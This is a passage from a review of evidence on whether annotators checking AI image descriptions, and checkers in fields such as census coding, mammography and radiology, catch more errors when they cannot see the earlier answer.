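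Training may account for much of the difference. Trained annotators wrote the captions in TUNA-Bench, one of the older datasets, and these scored 4.9 for both subjects and motion, while the crowdworkers' captions scored 3.4 and 3.5. However, the TUNA-Bench captions scored only 2.2 on camera work. This comparison is weak evidence because the videos were different, and Cen and colleagues warn against comparing scores across datasets.

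The figures on time are more favourable to CHAI. Captioning a video took about 15 minutes either with CHAI or from scratch, but the CHAI captions averaged 405 words, compared with 110 for those the crowdworkers wrote from scratch. The CHAI time is the total for the five parts of the caption. It probably excludes labelling, which annotators do on a separate platform.

The strongest evidence for showing people a draft comes from CHAI, which begins with a form of blind viewing. Annotators watch the video and fill in a kind of checklist before any caption exists. Their labels seem to help with camera work, where vision-language models working alone are weakest. With the labels, the camera drafts scored 4.4 out of 5, the highest of the five parts. Nobody compared drafts made with and without the labels, so it is unclear how much of that score is due to them.

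The labels mostly cover camera work and film technique. For the kitchen photograph, they would record the camera angle and the framing but not the number of chairs. For the chairs, the toaster and the towel, CHAI relies on well-trained people who check the model's text against the image and must also report omissions, but they still leave errors. Cen and colleagues trained a model on critiques from before and after the reviewers' corrections, and tested how often it scored the better of two captions higher. It did so 73.1% of the time with the uncorrected critiques and 89.8% with the corrected ones, which suggests that the reviewers had a lot to correct.

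### Radiologists who edit AI reports

Radiologists have tested drafts on a far larger scale, because hospitals want to save them time. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a group of 12 hospitals that had begun to offer AI drafts for X-ray reports. They compared 11,980 reports that began as drafts with the same number that the same radiologists had written earlier without drafts. Average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy or the rate of omissions. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports with drafts and 16 of those without.

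This was ordinary clinical work rather than a randomised experiment. The reviewers could also see the finished report, so their own checking was text-visible. If a small fracture was missing from the draft and the radiologist overlooked it, the reviewer may well have missed it too.

Other studies found that drafts improved reports. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Readers also missed fewer findings. For example, they caught 90.8% of cases in which the central part of the chest looked too wide, compared with 84.3% without drafts. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that made the model, according to the review.

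In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, two junior radiologists reported on each patient's X-ray, one by editing the model's draft and the other from scratch. The edited reports averaged 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for those written from scratch. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that using the draft saved 39 seconds out of 181 in complex cases.

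Drafts may do so little harm on average partly because they are nearly as good as radiologists' own reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, another review, describes a large comparison in which raters noted missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. They also noted false findings slightly more often in the AI reports (11.3% against 9.7%).

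Averages show little about what happens when a draft is wrong, the case that matters most for checking a model. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested this by planting one to three errors in half of its drafts. Reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the number of clinically significant errors did not change significantly. But only three radiologists took part, so the study could have missed even a fairly large increase in errors. In the mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers, although those readers were reacting to a suggested category rather than editing a report.

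Drafts may be riskiest where they save the most time. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, drafts reduced the median reporting time for chest X-rays from two minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal ones. A draft that misses the only abnormality on an X-ray reads like a report on a normal one, so a radiologist may spend too little time on the image to notice the error.

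Radiologists may be able to work safely from a draft because they look at the image carefully before they rely on the text. Those who tried *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a model that drafts reports on CT scans, said that it cut their average reporting time from about 26 minutes to 13. They also said that they had missed nothing in their own review of the scans, which they credited to the care they took. These are impressions, not a test of accuracy, but the radiologists describe a habit that a describe-first protocol would require. Annotators need that requirement more, because they have neither a radiologist's training nor a standard routine for searching a photograph of a kitchen.

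Adding a person does not always improve on the model. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), the AI alone did better than the residents and medical students who used it. The researchers suggest that it may matter whether readers see the AI's output from the start or only after their own reading, but they did not test this.

### When a draft helps

A draft is worth showing when it is better than what the person would have written alone. This depends on the model, since a six-word caption gives people little to build on. It also depends on whether the describer knows the right words. The crowdworkers in Cen and colleagues' project called a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves one way while the lens zooms the other, a "weird warping effect". A draft can supply the proper term, just as ChatGPT supplied the vocabulary of HCI. Drafts also help with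 long descriptions, because few people will write 400 careful words from scratch.

These advantages matter less for checking a description of a kitchen. Almost anyone can name a toaster, and an annotator does not need 400 words to record three chairs and a towel against a lit burner. A draft from the model being checked would also expose the annotator to its mistakes from the start.

Projects can give describers some of the same help without showing them a draft. Mack and colleagues also tested versions of the alt-text box that listed what to include, such as the subject, the action and the setting. Compared with PowerPoint's usual box, these prompts led to better descriptions for 12 of 24 images and worse ones for three. Five participants said the prompts made them look more closely or add detail. For specialised images, a project could add a glossary or have annotators label defined features,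 as CHAI does, and keep the model's text hidden until they finish.

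## Do checkers who cannot see the earlier answer catch more errors?

Checkers who cannot see the earlier answer usually catch more errors, but the gain varies a good deal, and they often raise more false alarms. The evidence comes from people checking codes, addresses, mammograms and labels on text, not descriptions of images.

Statistical offices have the longest experience with blind checking. Their clerks read written answers, such as a cause of death or a job title, and assign each one a numeric code from a long list. In dependent verification, a second clerk sees the first clerk's code and decides whether to change it, much as an annotator does in text-visible checking. In independent verification, the second clerk codes the same record without seeing the first code, and a computer or another person compares the two. This resembles a describe-first protocol with separate comparison,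 except that both answers are codes chosen by people.

### Clerks who can see the first code

Dependent verifiers, who see the first coder's answer, often miss half of the errors. Lyberg (1986) found in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that they missed more when the code was harder. In one sample from Sweden's 1965 census, verifiers reduced the number of errors from 19 to 9 for a simple one-digit code, which recorded each person's relationship to the head of the household, but only from 80 to 53 for three-digit industry codes.

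Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, cites American studies in which verifiers who could see the first clerk's codes accepted as many as 70% of the wrong ones. They almost never replaced a right code with a wrong one, so nearly all their mistakes were failures to correct the first clerk. Harris adds that this method, called dependent verification, works better for simple items such as age and sex than for medical codes, which take judgement. By analogy, an annotator who can see the model's text may be fairly reliable at checking obvious details, such as white cabinets, but not details that take judgement, such as what is in a dark corner.

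Missed errors also distort decisions about whole batches. Suppose that a share $p$ of the codes in a batch is wrong and the verifier misses a share $m$ of the errors. The verifier then marks a share $q = p(1-m)$ of the codes as wrong. Under one of the plans that Harris describes, a batch passes if the verifier finds no more than seven errors in a sample of 90 codes, which has the probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{90}{k} q^k (1-q)^{90-k}$$

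If 14% of the codes are wrong, the batch has a 5.3% chance of passing if the verifier catches every error, and a 70.6% chance if the verifier misses half of them. A project that accepts a set of captions whenever annotators find few enough mistakes in a sample likewise risks accepting a faulty set because the annotators missed errors.

### A closer contest

The most detailed comparison is less favourable to hiding the first code. Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, used 8,973 American death certificates from 1974, with almost 28,000 codes. Three clerks had already coded each certificate independently as part of their normal work. For the study, a verifier checked the first clerk's codes with those codes in view. One expert then coded the certificate after seeing the codes of the first clerk and one other clerk,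 and another expert coded it without seeing any codes. Harris and French used the codes from the expert who saw no codes, corrected for that expert's own mistakes, as the best estimate of how often the first clerks were wrong.

| How the researchers estimated the first clerks' error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| An expert who saw no earlier codes (best estimate) | 4.27% |
| A majority vote of three independent clerks | 3.75% |
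| A verifier who saw the first clerk's codes | 3.67% |
| An expert who settled disagreements between two clerks | 3.05% |

The verifiers found 811 of the 1,180 errors, missed 369, and marked 357 correct codes as wrong. Because the misses and false alarms almost cancelled out, their unadjusted error rate was 4.24%, very close to the best estimate. (Harris and French lowered this rate to 3.67% because verifiers in normal work could change an ambiguous code without counting it as an error.) Judged only by how many errors they reported, the verifiers seem to have done about as well as the three independent clerks. Someone comparing ways to check a model therefore needs to know which claims the annotators got wrong, not just how many they rejected.

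Even so, these verifiers missed only 31% of the errors, compared with 70% in the worst of the earlier studies. They were among the office's best coders, they knew that researchers would review their work, and they had no time pressure. In normal work in 1973, the office paid cash awards for high output and rarely reviewed what verifiers did. A verifier had to retype a record only after changing it, so agreeing was the quickest way to get through a batch. The office estimated an error rate of 2.5% that year using dependent verification, and 3.2% the following year using independent verification, with almost the same staff and instructions.

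A project that has to show annotators the model's text could adopt some of these conditions, such as reviewing a sample of their verdicts and not paying them by volume. Harris and French doubted that an office could maintain such conditions, partly because reviewing the verifiers uses up much of the money that dependent verification saves.

The study also contains a fairer test of the effect of seeing earlier codes, because the same six experts worked both with and without them, on different batches. After correction for the experts' own mistakes, their estimate of the first clerks' error rate was 4.27% when they saw no codes and 3.60% when they saw two sets. The size of this difference is uncertain because Harris and French decided which expert was wrong partly by counting the votes of clerks whose codes one of the experts had seen. But the difference suggests that even very good coders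 find fewer errors when they can see someone else's answer.

### Two coders and an adjudicator

The lowest figure in the table, 3.05%, is low for a different reason, which is that an adjudicator looks only at disagreements. The two clerks gave the same code in 25,897 of 27,952 comparisons. In the other 2,055, the experts found 852 errors by the first clerk, or 3.05% of all the codes. Counting the same experts' verdicts on every code raises the figure to 4.11%, so about a quarter of the errors they found were in codes on which the clerks agreed.

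People who work independently can't copy each other, but they can still make the same mistake. Lyberg gives the example of a diagnosis that clerks should code as 111, or as 123 if a second diagnosis also appears on the certificate. Two clerks who have not read the rule about the second diagnosis will both write 111 and outvote a colleague who has. In the death-certificate study, when two clerks outvoted a third, the independent expert agreed with only the third clerk in 18% of those cases.

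The same thing could happen with the kitchen photograph. If a coat over the back of a chair looks like another chair, both the describer and the model may count four chairs, and nobody will look again because the two agree. A project can estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of the claims on which the description and the model agree.

Despite this weakness, the American office adopted a system of two coders and an adjudicator for its medical codes in 1982. Three coders had previously coded every sampled record, but Harris pointed out that the third was seldom necessary. All three had agreed on about 90% of the codes, and a unanimous code was right 98.5% of the time. When only two agreed, their code was right just under 80% of the time. Under the new system, two people code each sampled record independently, and a third looks only at the codes on which they differ, which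 Harris put at 6.7% of the total. He expected the new system to produce the right code about 97% of the time, the same as before.

The annual cost of checking fell by 75%. Using fewer people per record explains only part of this, since replacing two checkers with one and an occasional adjudicator saves a little under half of the work. The office also began to check smaller samples, which let more bad batches through. For death certificates, a batch with 10% errors had almost no chance of passing under the old sampling plan, but a 30% chance under the new one.

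### Errors planted in lists of homes

In the experiment most like checking a description, field workers checked lists of homes. Survey organisations need a list of every home in an area, and they often give a field worker an existing list to correct on site. In *Errors in Housing Unit Listing and Their Effects on Survey Estimates*, Eckman (2010) deliberately deleted 556 real homes from the lists for 49 areas across the United States and added 421 invented ones. The deleted homes are like omissions in a model's description, and the invented ones are like false claims. Eleven field workers corrected these lists, while others listed the same areas from scratch.

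| Share that appeared on the finished list | Workers who corrected a list | Workers who started from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Homes that Eckman had left on the list | 96.1% | 86.7% |
| Real homes that Eckman had deleted | 64.7% | 81.7% |
| Homes that Eckman had invented | 25.1% | 6.6% |

(The figures are for the 46 areas in which Eckman could match all the lists. A few of the invented homes may have turned out to exist.)

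Workers who started from scratch did better on both kinds of planted error. They found more of the deleted homes and listed very few of the invented ones. Every worker who corrected an existing list failed to restore at least one deleted home. Differences in skill probably don't explain this, because the workers who corrected lists had more experience and education overall.

The corrected lists were still more complete, with about 94% of all the real homes, deleted or not, compared with 86% for the lists made from scratch. Similarly, people who started with a good draft of an image description produced better text but kept some of the draft's mistakes. Workers should therefore be given the old list if an organisation only wants a good list, but not if it wants to know what is wrong with the old one.

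When Eckman asked workers how they had made their decisions, some said they could not tell how many apartments were in locked buildings and could only trust the list. Deleting a home from the list caused more errors in apartment buildings than in single-family houses, and workers were least likely to restore homes when Eckman had deleted the whole building. An annotator looking at the dark corner of the kitchen similarly has little but the text to go on.

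Workers given less accurate lists were less likely to restore the missing homes, although Eckman had expected them to become suspicious and check more carefully. The planted errors amounted to only about 6% of entries in the best lists and 12% in the worst, so the workers may not have noticed the difference. Even so, a project should not count on annotators becoming more careful on their own when a model gets worse.

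Instructions may also partly explain why a quarter of the invented homes were not removed. Trainers told workers to include a home when in doubt, because a missing home harms a survey more than an extra one. Annotators told to reject only clear mistakes might similarly accept a mention of a toaster when they aren't sure the image shows one.

### Second readers of mammograms

In many breast-screening programmes, two specialists read each mammogram. Cancers they miss are often diagnosed in the next few years, which gives researchers a better standard for judging accuracy than another expert's opinion. Over 87,487 screens, one programme in the south of the Netherlands hid the first reader's decision from the second in some months and showed it in others. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, report that the programme detected 83% of cancers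 when it hid the decision and 76% when it did not. For every 1,000 women, hiding the decision led to about 0.9 more cancers found at screening but also 4.4 more recalls for further tests.

The extra false alarms arise because the programme recalled a woman if either reader thought it necessary, so the second reader could add recalls but never cancel one. A second reader who sees that a colleague has cleared a mammogram may defer, and so add fewer recalls than one who doesn't know. Most of what only one reader finds suspicious is harmless, so most of the additional recalls are false alarms. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, counted the additional recalls in 99,013 Dutch screens. First readers recalled 2,928 women, and second readers who could not see their decisions added 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530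 did not.

An annotation project that rejects a claim whenever either of two people objects to it should likewise expect to catch more invented objects but also reject more real ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected claims, since a wrong rejection does little harm if someone reviews it.

At English screening centres, a third reader or a group makes the decision when the first two readers disagree. Cooper and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women at 43 of these centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. The centres that hid it recalled fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%), and both groups of centres detected about 82% of cancers. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer at centres that hid the decision, against 20.6% at the others.

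The second readers' behaviour suggests why. Among women attending for the first time whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases when they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% when they could not. A woman whose recall was copied went for tests without a third opinion. When the readers worked separately, they disagreed on more of these doubtful cases, and the third reader could stop some of the recalls. This is a good reason for an annotation project that uses blind viewing to have an adjudicator settle disputed claims instead of rejecting them all.

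This comparison was observational, so the centres that hid decisions may have differed in other ways. Their first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women. Cooper and colleagues found similar results in the six centres that used both methods, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

The Dutch and English results also point to different kinds of copying. In England, seeing a colleague's decision to recall affected the second reader, but seeing a decision to clear the mammogram made almost no difference. In the Dutch programme, copying a recall would have changed nothing, because the woman was going to have more tests anyway. The additional cancers there were probably found by second readers who no longer knew that a colleague had seen nothing wrong. If annotators resemble the English readers, the model's text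 will lead them to accept the toaster but will not make them less likely to notice the burning towel. If they resemble the Dutch readers, the text may lead them to accept the toaster and also make them less likely to notice the towel.

Some systems hide the first reader's decision unless the second reader chooses to look at it. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied one such system in Scotland, using 83,265 sets of mammograms and 11 readers. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, which suggests that they looked and deferred. The software did not record who had looked, so it is unclear whether second readers copied a colleague or revised their own opinion. The researchers found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but they had few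 readers and no data on cancers that appeared between screenings. An annotation tool could avoid this uncertainty by recording when someone opens the model's text.

### Labels suggested by a language model

The first answers in all these studies came from people, but Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a similar comparison with answers from language models. They recruited 410 online workers, most of whom labelled excerpts from conversations about vaccines and COVID-19 in New York, using 20 possible labels such as "Employers" and "Getting back to normal". Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

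When workers saw no suggestions, their labels included 40% of those that GPT-4 had chosen for the same excerpts. When they saw GPT-4's labels, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. One version told workers that the suggestions came from AI, and they still followed most of them. The change was large enough to alter a researcher's conclusions. Workers applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them.

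Schroeder and colleagues then treated the workers' labels as the right answers and scored the models against them. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, another language model, scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same two comparisons.

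It seems more likely that each group moved towards the labels of whichever model it had seen than that people recognised correct answers. Schroeder and colleagues compared the two models' labels with each other, and the score was only 0.62. If people had been recognising correct answers, both groups should have moved towards the same labels. Good suggestions may still have helped people notice labels they would have missed. This is hard to rule out because the task is subjective and workers often disagreed with one another even without suggestions.

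This matters for benchmarks of vision-language models. If annotators produce the official answers by correcting one model's text, that model may score better than an equally accurate model. The size of the effect on images is unknown. It is probably smaller for tasks with a right answer that anyone can check, such as counting chairs, than for judgments such as whether a conversation is about trust.

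GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without them and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw the suggestions also felt more confident, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

### Comparing descriptions instead of codes

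These studies show fairly consistently that people tend to accept an answer they can see. The tendency appears among clerks, field workers, radiologists and online workers, so annotators who read a model's description probably share it. It is much less certain that hiding the earlier answer would work as well for descriptions as it does for codes.

Independent verification is practical for clerks' codes because they are short and a computer can match them instantly. In the American system, only about 7% needed a third person. But two descriptions of a kitchen will differ in almost every phrase, even if both are accurate. If a person writes that the cup is next to the sink and the model writes that it is to the left of the sink, someone has to decide whether these conflict. Sending every such difference to an adjudicator would save little work compared with having that person check the whole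 description.

Even coding tasks do not always have a single right answer. Harris and French let their experts enter more than one version when they thought several were acceptable. At least one expert did so for 684 of the 8,973 certificates, but both did for only 114, so they often disagreed about which cases were ambiguous. Descriptions allow far more acceptable answers. A project that counts every difference as a model error will mark the model wrong for using different words, or for calling a stool a chair.

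The evidence applies most directly to designs that produce short answers, such as checklists and neutral questions, and to tasks such as copying the text on a sign or a value in a chart. It applies less well to free descriptions, which may not mention the detail being checked.

Eckman's lists show how serious that problem can be. Like a free description, a list made from scratch has gaps, and the workers who made one left out about 13% of the homes that were correctly on the original list. If the survey office had tried to remove the invented homes by deleting every address missing from the new lists, it would have removed about 380 of the 410 invented homes in the matched areas. It would also have removed more than 1,100 of the 8,519 homes that Eckman had left alone. If those homes were all real, three out of every four deleted addresses would have been real.

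## What happens when one person commits to a view and then sees the model's answer?

People who answer before they see the model's answer usually keep their own. This protects them from some of the model's mistakes, but it also leads them to reject some correct answers, so their overall accuracy changes little. In a same-person comparison, the annotator who described the image also judges the model's text, and so has to decide whether to keep the original description. Blinded second readers of mammograms don't face this choice, because someone else compares the two decisions. In most of the experiments, as in the coding studies, people gave short answers, so the results are weaker evidence about free descriptions.

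### Radiologists who answered first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) most directly compares committing to a view first with seeing the model's answer from the start. Nineteen radiologists at a pet healthcare company each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and put a red flag beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other eight judged all 33 findings first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could change their answers. Between 10 and 13 experts had already labelled each X-ray, and the researchers treated a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it.

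| | AI shown at once (11 people) | AI shown after a first answer (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists accepted | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| X-rays for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

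("Clear-cut" findings are those on which Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least.)

The flags seem to have influenced the radiologists who saw them from the start. The AI's confidence was almost the same for findings just below and just above the 60% threshold, but only those above it had a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI at once reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Among those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%, a smaller jump. The order made almost no difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into these findings and paid less attention to the flags.

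The comparison for cases in which the AI was wrong matters most for checking a model, but it is very uncertain. The standard errors for the two groups imply a standard error of about 4.5 points for the difference, so chance could easily explain a gap of 4 points.

Even if the gap is real, answering first also lost 2 points when the AI was right. On these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than a third of the time. The kitchen description is wrong in two claims out of ten, so answering first is worthwhile there only if accepting a false claim is more than twice as bad as rejecting a true one. That is a reasonable view for a project meant to find the model's mistakes.

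The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. Changing more might have made them more accurate. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was 4 points more accurate overall, so it must have been right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. But only about half of its flags were correct, which may be why the radiologists didn't trust it.

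Radiologists who recorded their own findings first missed 8% of the clear-cut findings that the AI had correctly flagged, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI at once. They were less accurate overall because they reported more findings that were not there, and they mostly kept these answers after seeing that the AI had not flagged them. An annotator could similarly keep insisting on something that is not in the photograph.

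The interface may also have discouraged changes, because the radiologists had to go back over a form they had already completed. Fogliato and colleagues suggest showing people only the answers on which they and the AI disagree. In a describe-first protocol, the annotator could see "three chairs" beside "four chairs" instead of rereading both descriptions.

The similar average times are encouraging, but the first step may still add some time. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per X-ray and the slowest more than six, and with that much variation, 19 people are too few to detect a moderate difference.

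### People can still follow a wrong answer

An annotator who has already answered can still defer to the model. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing another one, much as a vision-language model might misread a photograph.

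Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. When a wrong suggestion appeared immediately, people picked the right ingredient to replace only 8% of the time. They did so 27% of the time with the three designs that made them pause or act first, and 49% of the time with no AI. The three designs thus recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. They also reduced over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed, from 64% to 48%.

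Over all the meals, though, people picked the right ingredient about as often with the three designs (57%) as when they saw the suggestion immediately (56%). This implies that people did worse with the three designs when the suggestion was right, with roughly 67% correct against 72%. The trade-off is the same as in the X-ray study. Participants also rated the three designs as more complex.

Buçinca and colleagues first analysed the three designs together, so the 48% is a combined result, not one for answering first alone. When they compared the designs with one another, they found no significant differences. If a 30-second wait works just as well, a project could get some of the protection without asking for a first answer, but it would have no record of the person's own view to compare with the model's text.

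Other experiments on the order of answers have found small effects or none. Fogliato and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's were only slightly more accurate. They also cite an earlier experiment by Fogliato that found no difference in accuracy. Participants in that experiment predicted whether offenders would be arrested again, so they had no image to look at again.

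People also tend to spend much less time on the second judgement than on the first. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), 304 people watched short videos, some of them deepfakes in which neural networks had altered the person's face. Participants moved a slider to record how confident they were that a video was fake or real, then saw a detection model's estimate and could move the slider again. They spent a median of 22 seconds on the first answer and 3 seconds on deciding whether to change it.

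Without help, these participants were right 66% of the time on the main set of videos, compared with 80% for the model. People who could see the model's estimates were collectively more accurate than either people or the model alone, but wrong estimates often made them less accurate. Some wrong estimates were very confident, such as the 2% chance the model gave that a deepfake of Kim Jong-un was fake.

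Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the model's estimate, so it can't show whether the order helped. It does show that answering first is not enough to stop people from following a wrong estimate. Three seconds is also too short for an annotator to recount the chairs and look into the dark corner again. To ensure a proper second look, a project could require annotators to mark the part of the photograph that changed their minds.

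### Who decides what the right answer was

To measure whether the model's answer helped or misled people, researchers need a reference standard, a set of answers they treat as correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the result can depend on which standard they choose. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays.

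Each student did the task in two sessions 28 days apart, one without AI and one with it. In the AI session, they first used a short checklist to tick any features they saw, such as bony growths or a narrowed joint. They then gave a yes-or-no diagnosis and rated their confidence. They saw the AI's diagnosis, with a heat map over the X-ray, only after this, and then gave a final answer.

The checklist did not make the students more accurate. They were right 60.4% of the time before seeing the AI's answer, the same as in the session without a checklist. This suggests that a checklist is mainly useful for recording answers to compare with the model's, although people who know what the features look like might benefit more from it.

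After seeing the AI's answer, the students changed their diagnoses far more readily than the veterinary radiologists had. According to the labels in the public repository that supplied the X-rays, 184 of the 2,550 diagnoses changed from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, raising accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

A radiologist and two trainee radiologists also graded the X-rays without seeing the repository's labels. After discussing their disagreements, they put 23 of the 50 in a borderline grade between healthy and arthritic. For the other 27, if the panel's grades are taken as correct, people who saw the AI's answer corrected 61 diagnoses and changed 40 from right to wrong, a gain of only 1.5 points.

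Most of the difference comes from the 23 borderline X-rays. Judged by the repository's labels, students who saw the AI's answer corrected 116 diagnoses on those images and changed 26 from right to wrong. That net gain of 90 is nearly three-quarters of the AI's total net benefit. The AI was trained on other X-rays from the same repository, and it agreed with the repository's labels on 15 of the 23. Switching to the AI's answer on a borderline X-ray therefore usually counted as a correction, even though the panel could not say whether the knee was arthritic.

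The rest of the difference comes from five X-rays that were labeled healthy in the repository but arthritic by the panel. The AI also classified three of them as arthritic. A student who switched from "healthy" to "arthritic" on one of those three changed a right answer to a wrong one under the repository's labels, but corrected a mistake under the panel's.

Even the kind of mistake that people accept from the AI can depend on the standard, though the students' answers stay the same. If the borderline knees count as healthy, most of the over-reliance (247 of 354 cases) was accepting arthritis that wasn't there. If they count as arthritic, all 533 cases were accepting that a diseased knee was healthy.

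The panel's grades may be no closer to the truth than the repository's. Its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the full scale before they met to discuss the X-rays, and they tended to give higher grades than the repository. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the result depends on which grades are used as the standard. No group saw the AI's answer from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether committing first protected the students.

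The same problem could distort a test of describe-first protocols. Suppose the official answers for the kitchen photograph come from a caption by a similar model, which also reported a toaster in the dark corner. Annotators who accept the toaster will count as correct, so if blind viewing leads more of them to reject it, the protocol will seem to have made them less accurate. A fair test needs official answers that do not come from a related model, and a separate category for things that nobody can settle from the image.

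### Do people cling to their first answers?

The main objection to committing first is that people may anchor on their own answers. Suppose an annotator carelessly writes that the cup is to the right of the sink, and the model correctly says it is on the left. If the annotator won't reconsider, they will mark the model's true claim as false.

The largest recent analysis suggests that people are slow to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, including data from Groh and colleagues, on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos. People's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

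Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which nobody has to reconsider. One person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

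Their model of the two methods shows where the difference comes from. Let $h$ be the chance that a person working alone is right and $m$ the chance that the AI is right. Let $k$ be the chance that someone who is right keeps their answer when the AI is wrong, and $s$ the chance that someone who is wrong switches when the AI is right. If people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, and people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the accuracy of a person with advice is

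$$A = hm + h(1-m)k + (1-h)ms$$

The first term covers cases in which both are right from the start, the second those in which only the person is right and keeps their answer, and the third those in which only the AI is right and the person switches to its answer. With a tie-breaker, both $k$ and $s$ become $h$, because the second person has the same chance of being right whoever made the mistake. A tie-breaker who is right 90% of the time should therefore do better than people who keep 80% of their correct answers and switch to 34% of the AI's correct ones.

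In practice, the tie-breakers' mistakes were related to the AI's. Tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong, probably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. They were more accurate overall than the original judges because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. At these rates, they would do worse than the original judges if the AI were wrong in more than about 53% of disagreements.

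Disagreements about everyday photographs could well pass that point. An annotator who has counted three chairs and then sees the model's "four" is more likely to be right, so reluctance to change does less harm. Tie-breakers would also do better than 47% on something as simple as counting chairs. They would be most useful for unclear details, but they are also most likely to repeat the model's mistake on those details.

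The analysis has other limits. Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-breaks by pairing answers that people had already given without AI. The percentages for switching and keeping answers are estimates from a statistical model, and only five datasets had the same people judging the same cases with and without advice.

People who answer first and then reject the AI's answer may be anchoring on their first answer, or they may distrust the AI whenever they see it. In the dog study, radiologists who answered first rejected 35% of the AI's flags, while those who saw the AI at once still rejected 29%. Most of the first group's rejections would therefore probably have happened even if they had seen the AI at once.

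### What a recorded first answer makes visible

The best reply to this objection is that a recorded first answer lets someone else check what changed and what did not. Forensic scientists have a rule for this, called linear sequential unmasking, which requires experts to examine the evidence from the crime scene and document what they see before they look at anything from the suspect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing. An expanded version covers all the information in a case and starts with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias the expert. For an annotator, the photograph corresponds to the crime-scene evidence, and the model's text corresponds to the suspect's sample.

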